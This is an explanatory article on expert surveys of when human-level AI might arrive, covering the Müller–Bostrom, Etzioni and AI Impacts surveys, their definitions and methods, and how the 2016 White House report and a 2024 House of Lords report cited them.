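# Expert forecasts of human-level AI and their use in government and parliamentary reports

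## What surveys of AI timelines ask

Expert forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when machines will be able to do everything, or nearly everything, that people can do. Researchers have gathered such estimates by questionnaire many times since 2012, mostly from people who publish at or attend AI conferences. The White House drew on the results in a 2016 report, and a UK House of Lords committee did so in 2024, both to explain how seriously a government should take the gravest risks from AI. Whether the answers can support such conclusions depends a good deal on how respondents understood the questions, and the questionnaires differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

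### A year and a curve

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. People often give a single year, which doesn't show how uncertain they are. Someone who answers "2050" may be nearly sure of that year, or may see it as the middle of a range that runs from next year into the next century. The better surveys therefore ask for probabilities, such as how likely the capability is to exist by 2030 and by 2040. Plotted by year, the answers form a curve that starts low and rises. It can never fall, because a capability that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. It need not reach 100 per cent, because a forecaster may doubt that the capability will ever arrive.

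An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, answer a survey in 2020.

| Chance of arrival by | Ada | Ben | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 2035 | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 2040 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 66% | 90% | 78% |
| 2080 | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| 2100 | 90% | 98% | 94% |

Ada's 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates are 2030, 2050 and 2100. Ben's are 2040, 2050 and 2060. They have the same 50 per cent date, called the median date, but Ada sees a one in five chance that the capability exists by 2035, while Ben sees a one in twenty-five chance. This probability of arrival well before the median date is called the early tail, and readers cannot work it out from the median alone.

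*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers that 1,714 AI researchers gave in October 2023 to a question about when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A civil servant could accurately summarise it as "around the middle of the century" or as "a one in ten chance within about four years".

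Which summary matters depends on the decision. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by Benjamin Todd for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing, and compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30 per cent of experts expect to explode. The comparison is a little too simple, since a passenger can take the next flight at small cost, while precautions against AI may cost much more. But it shows why a median is the wrong number for deciding whether to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, likewise advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios and to stop optimising around point estimates.

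### Human level at what?

"Human-level AI" is a loose term, so every survey team has to define it more precisely. Policy reports more often use artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that AGI has no universal definition, but that it typically means a possible future system that does at least as well as humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and checks for it with the test batteries that psychologists give to people.

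The surveys that official reports cite most use two other terms. Grace and colleagues told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

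Whether a system counts as human-level AI depends on the questionnaire's definition. A system that outperforms every lawyer and programmer at desk work but cannot install the electrical wiring in a new house could well be AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tests leave out manual skill. It would not be HLMI, because wiring is a task it cannot do. FAOL would not have arrived either, because no machine could take over the occupation of electrician.

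The difference can be many years. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed 39 tasks. In the combined forecast, all but six had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was wiring a new home, which was forecast to reach an even chance in 17 years.

Surveys also differ on how much the system may cost. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the arrival of a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of the human labour. A system that cost four times a lawyer's wage would be within this price limit but too expensive to count as HLMI.

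Forecasts also depend on the share of tasks that a definition covers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could do given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90 per cent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50 years. An official who confuses "nearly everything" with "everything" can therefore misdate a forecast by a generation, even when quoting its numbers correctly.

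The 2023 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do an electrician's job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. The definitions alone can hardly explain a difference of 69 years, so at least part of it probably comes from how respondents reacted to the questions.

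Specialists also confuse these terms. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not deployment. They also link the 2023 results to an older and easier definition of HLMI, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same initials in a third sense, for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Its forecasters' median for that was 2030, which is not comparable with the 2047 estimate because the latter also covers physical work.

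Some forecasts that sound like AGI timelines have an even narrower target. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. This is not a forecast of HLMI, although such a system might go on to speed up everything else.

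These dates also leave open when the rest of the world would notice. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Two ways to ask

Surveys ask about AI timelines in one of two ways. A fixed-probabilities question asks in how many years the probability of human-level AI will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Ada, answering in 2020, would write 10, 30 and 80 years. A fixed-years question asks for the probability of human-level AI within given numbers of years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by the research group that runs the survey, half of the people who got the HLMI question were asked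 for probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Ada would write 10, 30 and 66 per cent.

The choice makes no difference to Ada's forecasts, because she has a full probability curve in mind and reads both sets of answers off it. Most real respondents do not have such a curve, and they systematically give later forecasts when asked fixed-years questions.

Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team turns each set of three into a full curve. The team then combines everyone's curves into one, called the aggregate forecast. AI Impacts does this by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, as in the last column of the table. Other groups use different methods. The AI Futures Project, for example, reports the median of the forecasters' median dates, which gives a single year but doesn't show how likely much earlier or later dates are.

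Averaging forecasters' probability curves can also mislead by hiding disagreement. If one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another gives 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so 2040 becomes the group's median date even though neither forecaster thinks the odds are even. Likewise, an average of 10 per cent by 2030 could come from ten forecasters who each see a small chance, or from one who is certain and nine who rule it out. Readers need the individual answers to distinguish these cases, but official reports seldom print them.

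Readers can also overlook the conditions attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave AGI a median date of 2050, with a 25 per cent date of 2039 and a 75 per cent date of 2065. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which would put the date for an even chance some years after 2050.

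### When, whether, and how much to do

Even a perfect forecast of when human-level AI will arrive would not establish whether its arrival would cause a catastrophe or how much anyone should do about it now.

AI Impacts asked its respondents about the three separately. Its question about the effects of HLMI assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, whatever the date, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. If Ada and Ben both accept that figure, and it holds whenever HLMI comes, Ada's chance of an arrival by 2035 that ends extremely badly is 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 in 100. Ben's is 4 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 in 500. Their estimates of the near-term risk differ by a factor of five, even though they share a median date and a view of the danger.

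How much a government should spend on protections depends on what they cost, whether they would work, how long they would take to put in place and what else the money could do, and neither number measures any of these. AI researchers themselves distinguish importance from priority. When AI Impacts showed them an argument that highly capable systems may pursue goals at odds with human values, 86 per cent called it a real problem of at least moderate importance, but only 31 per cent thought that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that two officials who accept identical forecasts may reasonably decide on different policies. They add that dangerous capabilities, in cyber attack or biology for instance, may come before AGI on any definition, in which case the AGI date would be the wrong one to use in planning for those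 dangers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes existential risk more loosely, as "a global threat to human life". A war that killed a billion people would fit that description, but it might not be existential in the stricter sense, because survivors might be able to rebuild. Permanent subjection to machines would meet the stricter definition, though it might kill few people.

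That report mixes the three questions. In three consecutive paragraphs, the committee cites survey figures for human-level intelligence, judges how likely existential risks are within a decade, and warns that such concerns must not distract the government from more immediate risks.

The House appoints members to a committee of this kind to examine a subject, take evidence and publish conclusions and recommendations, most of them for the government. The committee's report is neither law nor government policy. Ministers normally reply within two months, though Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House, told the House of Lords (2026) in a written answer that 29 committee reports had gone without a reply past the recommended time since September 2024. The full House debated the language-models report in November 2024. The motion, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative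 AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), was that the House "takes note" of the report, wording that lets members discuss a report without endorsing anything in it.

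## Two early surveys and the dispute over what they showed

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". One answered 10 years, 17 answered 20, 19 answered 50 and 25 answered more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts with five people missing. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that this does not fit well with the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic.

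Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie did not rely on any of these answers, and wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop. In June 1972 he had also joined a small meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, about the threats that machine intelligence might pose. According to the history *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, the participants recognised such threats but thought it too early to act on them. That argument for waiting is therefore at least as old as the polling. The historian finds the participants' position disingenuous and attributes it partly to worry about research funding.

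### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom wanted the results for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argues that machines far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and that work on the problem should start well in advance.

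One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of grand claims for AI. Another group came from two linked conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Nearly all of them did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to its old goal of general intelligence. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

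Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it would put some people off. They asked instead about a "high-level machine intelligence" that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a much easier standard than the one AI Impacts later gave the same name. A machine that could replace an average accountant, driver or teacher, but not a good plumber, might well have met the 2012 definition, whatever it cost. They later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

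Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. This fixed-probabilities format tends to produce earlier dates. The dates in the table are medians.

| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
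| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These medians leave out everyone who ticked "never". That hardly affects the 50 per cent date, because only 7 people said the probability would never reach 50 per cent. But 28 people, about one in six, said it would never reach 90 per cent. Counting their answers as later than any date would probably move the 90 per cent median some way past 2075.

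Respondents also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. They divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which the questionnaire labelled "existential catastrophe". The next table gives medians for superintelligence and means for the long-run effects.

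| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
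| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The paper's abstract combines the last two columns into a chance of "about one in three" that the arrival of superintelligence turns out badly. But respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, not superintelligence, so anyone who doubted that something smarter would follow was judging a different future from the one in the abstract. The 18 per cent for an extremely bad outcome is also not comparable with the 5 per cent from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, because the 18 per cent is a mean, which a few very worried people can raise considerably, and the 5 per cent is a median.

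Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They still concluded that people should research the effects of superintelligence before it is too late. They also argued for this without relying on dates, saying they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity.

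### Who replied

People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those Müller and Bostrom approached, but more than two fifths of the 170 who replied. Only 29 of the replies came from the most-cited authors. Walsh (2017) objects to this mix in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, because researchers who chose to work on general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early.

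AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also supports the suspicion. It sorts published predictions made since 2000 by who made them, and finds a median of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The gap may reflect bias, since optimists are more likely to enter a field and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers may simply know more about the problem because they work on it, as AI Impacts acknowledges in its review of the surveys.

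In Müller and Bostrom's results, the median 50 per cent date varied by about a decade depending on which group was asked. It was 2040 for both the whole sample and the AGI group, and 2048 or 2050 for the other three groups. The groups hardly differed at 10 per cent, and at 90 per cent the most-cited authors were only five years later than the AGI group. The mean 50 per cent dates for those two groups were almost the same (2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors), though a handful of very late answers can shift a mean by decades. Reports citing the opinion of leading AI researchers should have quoted 2050, but 2040 was not wildly unrepresentative of them.

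Walsh repeated the question, with the same definition, in early 2017. The 200 authors from two leading AI conferences who replied gave a median date of 2061. Robotics experts gave 2065, and readers of a news article about AI gave 2039, almost the same as the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's sample. An excess of AGI enthusiasts in that sample can explain only part of the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061, since its most-cited authors gave 2050. The remaining 11 years must have some other source. For instance, Walsh's respondents chose from a short list of dates, and they did so after judging whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have made them think about the difficulties.

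The groups disagreed much more about the danger of human-level AI than about when it would arrive. The AGI group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24 per cent on average and the philosophy group at 18 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the most-cited authors and 6 per cent for the Greek association. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90 per cent in the AGI group and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors. Correcting the headline figures for the mix of respondents would therefore move the date by about ten years but cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half.

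The sample may also have missed sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for arguing that AI would fail and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check for others like him, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied in the philosophy and most-cited groups and pressed them for an answer. Three of the 28 gave one. Two expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and one expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers could hardly have provided any.

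### Etzioni asks the fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that Bostrom's book had frightened the press and that its survey was a poor guide to what leading researchers believed. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to the field. AAAI asked them when humans would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

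Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the answers:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni (2016) published these figures that September in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He added the last two rows together and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5 per cent of the respondents. He also complained that Bostrom gave neither response rates nor the wording of the questions, and relied on data collected in Greece. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both the rates and the wording. Of the 170 replies, 69 did come from the Greek association or from people who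 had attended the Thessaloniki conference, but those two groups' 50 per cent dates were within two years of the most-cited authors' dates, and their 90 per cent dates were at least a decade later than the most-cited authors'.

### Why the results agree

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was a research associate of Bostrom's institute, and Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years". They argue that Etzioni's numbers are what one would expect from Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level machines to become even 50 per cent likely, so it is unsurprising that most of Etzioni's put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

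The arithmetic supports them. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is March 2041. A researcher who held exactly the median views of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors would give high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. She would give superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of following within two years and a 50 per cent chance within thirty. Joining these answers with straight lines gives about a 36 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2041, and combining them gives about an 8 per cent chance of superintelligence by then. The medians for the whole sample, including AGI enthusiasts, put the chance of superintelligence at about 17 per cent. In either case, someone with these views choosing among Etzioni's options would pick "more than 25 years". Etzioni's definition was also stricter, since it required machines to beat the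 best human minds in practically every field and not just in most professions.

If Clara also shared her group's average view of the outcome, she would put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 21 per cent, but Etzioni would still have counted her among the experts who don't think superintelligent AI is a threat.

The two surveys agree less closely on "never" answers. A quarter of the fellows answered "never", but only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that high-level machine intelligence would never become 50 per cent likely. Part of the difference must come from the harder milestone put to the fellows. Müller and Bostrom's sample may also have included more doubters than the 4 per cent, because 17.8 per cent ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to the goal. Most of them must still have given dates, so it is hard to know what they meant.

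Walsh is more cautious than Dafoe and Russell about the comparison. He says the two sets of answers look similar if Etzioni's question, "when do you think we will achieve" it, is read as "when will the chance reach 90 per cent", but Etzioni did not specify a level of confidence and his answer options were very wide. Walsh's caution is fair. The results are compatible but do not confirm each other, since a poll that cannot distinguish 2042 from 2500 is compatible with many forecasts.

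### Danger, horizons and the climate

The subtitle of Etzioni's article said that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell object that he had not asked them whether it was. They point out that Müller and Bostrom did ask about outcomes, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied put at least a 15 per cent chance on one that was "on balance bad" or extremely bad. This does not show that leading researchers expected a catastrophe, because the group is small and "on balance bad" covers much that falls short of extinction, but it is some evidence about danger, which Etzioni did not have.

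Dafoe and Russell next object to the phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The fellows had said only that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni added the idea that nobody need look further ahead than that, which turned a forecast into a dismissal. Russell has long warned about the risk, yet his answer was counted as evidence against it. Bostrom's answer would have been counted the same way, since he had written that the survey's medians put too little probability on late dates. *Superintelligence* explicitly does not argue that a breakthrough is near. Dafoe and Russell remark that the headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also overstate the result, because expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable, but it shows how much of Etzioni's headline came from his own interpretation.

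They then ask whether we should ignore catastrophic risks because most experts think they are more than 25 years away. By that logic, they say, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold the people who raise them. This is a decisive argument against the rule that anything more than 25 years off can wait, but it does less to show that AI deserves the same attention as the climate. Scientists can measure warming and know its mechanism, and each year's emissions make the later damage worse, whereas in 2016 nobody had built anything like human-level AI. Both problems may, however, need a long period of preparation. Two writers had already argued this about AI in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin anyway because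 they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

Dafoe and Russell also recount that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example is a good warning against saying "never", as 20 of the fellows had, but it is weak evidence about AI, since one could also collect cases in which the skeptics were right.

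### Etzioni's reply, and the case for his reading

*MIT Technology Review* printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, below Dafoe and Russell's article. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data, and said his article had offered some. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said the White House report on AI, which had just cited the Müller and Bostrom survey, had allayed some of that concern. He wrote that the two sides still differed on many details, but that "time will tell". Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute called the response constructive. Etzioni was gracious, but he didn't defend the 25-year horizon or explain how a question about dates could reveal what the fellows thought about danger.

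Etzioni had a better case than the one he made. His poll showed that leading researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. None of the 80 fellows who replied expected it within ten years, and only six expected it within 25. Readers could easily have believed otherwise from newspaper headlines like those at the start of his article, including one that AI was coming and could wipe us out. The poll was also a better sample of senior researchers than Müller and Bostrom's, with 80 replies and a response rate of 41 per cent, compared with 29 replies and a rate of 29 per cent. Dafoe and Russell would have had little to object to if Etzioni had written "the experts don't think superintelligent AI is imminent".

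Etzioni could also defend the claim about priorities without the poll. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from October 2016, he agreed that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or an indefinite future. But he did not want that discussion to distract people from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons, which were already pressing. This is a serious argument, because public attention is limited. In 2016, the best programs entered in a contest run by his institute could not score above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice part of a science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, so it was reasonable to doubt that anyone knew enough about superintelligent machines to do useful work on controlling them. AI has long since become too capable for that test to be a challenge.

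This argument requires the danger to be very distant, and the poll could not show that. In *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), Etzioni calls malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He told GeekWire it was "hundreds of years in the future". Some fellows agreed, and one commented that it would most likely take centuries. But none of the answer options separated those fellows from colleagues who expected superintelligence in 30 years, and a government might reasonably treat 30 years and 300 very differently.

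Etzioni also loosened the poll's definition in an interview with Scientific American. He said he had asked the fellows when there would be a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense", but he had asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Anyone who relied on the interview would have mistaken a forecast of superintelligence for one of human-level AI, and so thought the fellows expected human-level AI later than their answers implied.

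In 2020 Etzioni offered a version of his position that does not depend on a date. He proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would warn of human-level AI while there was still ample time to build off-switches and agree on limits. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his examples, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. The post also argues, partly in his favour, that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors came into practical use, though those solutions might not carry over to more general systems. This plan is more defensible than a 25-year cut-off because new evidence can trigger it. It works only if the time between the warning signs and the danger is longer than the time needed to build the protections, and Etzioni had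 not asked the fellows about either length of time.

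## The White House report of 2016

The White House report that Etzioni credited with calming some of the public concern was published on 12 October 2016, three weeks before his reply. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was written by a subcommittee formed that May to advise on AI across the federal government. The Council's Committee on Technology reviewed the text and agreed with it. Most of its 23 recommendations concern matters such as self-driving cars, open data, biased algorithms and the training of workers. The report spends less than a page on machines far more intelligent than people, and the committee concluded there that long-term concerns about them "should have little impact on current policy".

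### Four timelines

The report contains four statements about when human-level AI might arrive.

| Where it appears | Timeline | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| Covering letter | Machine intelligence comparable to that of humans is "very unlikely" in the next 20 years | None |
| Main text | General AI will not arrive "for at least decades" | A "consensus of the private-sector expert community" |
| Footnote 14, on the sentence above | Experts' expected dates range "from 2030 to centuries from now" | None for the range; examples of past over-optimism follow it |
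| Section on monitoring progress | Half of respondents thought General AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040 | Müller and Bostrom's survey |

John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the letter. The 20-year period it refers to ends in October 2036. The subcommittee called AGI "General AI" and defined it as a system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

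The four statements are consistent only if read loosely. In 2016 the year 2040 was 24 years away, which is just long enough to count as "decades". Experts who expected AGI in 2030 did not share the consensus, but a consensus can exist despite a few dissenters. The letter is harder to reconcile with the survey. A straight line between the survey's median dates for a 10 per cent chance (2022) and a 50 per cent chance (2040) gives about 41 per cent by 2036. The same calculation for the most-cited authors in the sample gives about 28 per cent, which few people would call "very unlikely".

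Definitions might explain part of the gap, since Müller and Bostrom's standard may be easier to meet than matching people at every cognitive task. But the subcommittee described the survey as covering "human-level General AI", so its readers could not know that the definitions differed. Holdren and Smith may also have disbelieved the respondents, whose predictions the subcommittee called "highly uncertain". That would be reasonable, but the judgment "very unlikely" would then need other support.

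The subcommittee reported the survey's median correctly but left out the date for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI. That date was only six years away, and knowing it would have made "at least decades" harder for readers to accept. The subcommittee also reported that 80 per cent of respondents believed General AI would eventually arrive, a figure that is hard to find in the survey. About 96 per cent of respondents gave a date for a 50 per cent chance, and about 84 per cent gave one for a 90 per cent chance.

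None of this affected the policy conclusion, which does not rely on the survey. The survey appears 15 pages after the conclusion, as an example of a method for tracking the field. The consensus appears on the page before the conclusion and is the only one of the four timelines that the Committee on Technology explicitly endorsed. Its origin matters because, if any of the four supports the view that policy can largely ignore superintelligent machines, it is this one.

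### Where the consensus came from

Footnote 14 does not name anyone who held the consensus view or cite a survey. After the range of dates, it gives examples of past overoptimism. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early hopes for machine translation were also far too high. The subcommittee then warned against assuming that a machine that can do one task will soon be able to do many.

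These examples justify distrust of confident early dates, but they give little support to "at least decades". If experts are bad at forecasting AI, their agreement that it is far away is also weaker evidence. In a later footnote, the subcommittee cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, yet Holdren and Smith made a confident forecast about the next 20 years. In their defence, it is usually safer to predict that a breakthrough won't come in a given period than that it will. The same footnote cited a review of 95 AI forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had predicted General AI within the next 20 years.

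The examples in footnote 14 are also one-sided, because they include only cases in which AI arrived later than predicted. Elsewhere, the subcommittee described how the pace of progress since 2010 had surprised experts. On a popular test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 per cent.

Officials may have picked up the consensus from the public. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five workshops in the summer of 2016 and invited written comments. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) limited responses to 2,000 words and set a deadline of 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House officials who worked on the report, announced that OSTP had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Some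 of the responses were one-line jokes. OSTP had asked for comments on topics including legal questions, safety and control, and incentive prizes, but had not asked when General AI would arrive.

OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the responses, and two of them resemble the consensus. AAAI, which had sent out Etzioni's poll four months earlier, wrote that most AI researchers "are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'". It gave no date and did not cite that poll or any other survey. The officers and advisers of ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, also cited no survey, but their wording was closer to the report's. They wrote, apparently as the view of most experts, that superintelligence "is decades away and might never be realized".

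Both societies wrote about superintelligence, but the consensus in the report is about General AI, which should come sooner. If officials relied on these letters, the report made General AI seem further off than the societies had said.

The phrase "private-sector" is puzzling too, because neither society is a business. The subcommittee probably meant everyone outside the federal government, since it also used the term for the workshops' co-hosts, which were universities and scientific associations. Companies said little about when human-level AI might arrive. Neither Microsoft nor X, the part of Google's parent company that works on its most ambitious projects, gave a date. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wrote that human-like AI was far beyond current technology and might never come, but it gave no estimate in decades.

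So the consensus could be a fair summary of what officials read and heard. Researchers had also told them that there was "no clear path toward General AI". But the report does not show whom officials counted as experts, how many they consulted, what they asked, how many disagreed or how sure anyone was. Etzioni's poll, published the month before, would have given some support to the claim of a consensus, because only 7.5 per cent of the fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, but footnote 14 does not mention it. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage that compares AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that officials had knowingly understated AI's importance to avoid alarming people. He was guessing at their motives, and they may well have meant what they wrote.

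One respondent, Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of a centre for the study of existential risk, cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and wrote that AGI might be only "decades away". He took the phrase from an AI researcher who had meant it to be reassuring, but to Price it meant that AGI could arrive in the lifetimes of today's children and grandchildren. He warned against leaving the problem to another decade or generation because other issues seemed more pressing, and he asked for a permanent government body with an explicitly long-term remit.

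### The same policies either way

The Committee on Technology justified its conclusion without mentioning a date. It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligent machines are sound. It said officials should address existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on what AI might be able to do in the longer term and how to handle the resulting problems.

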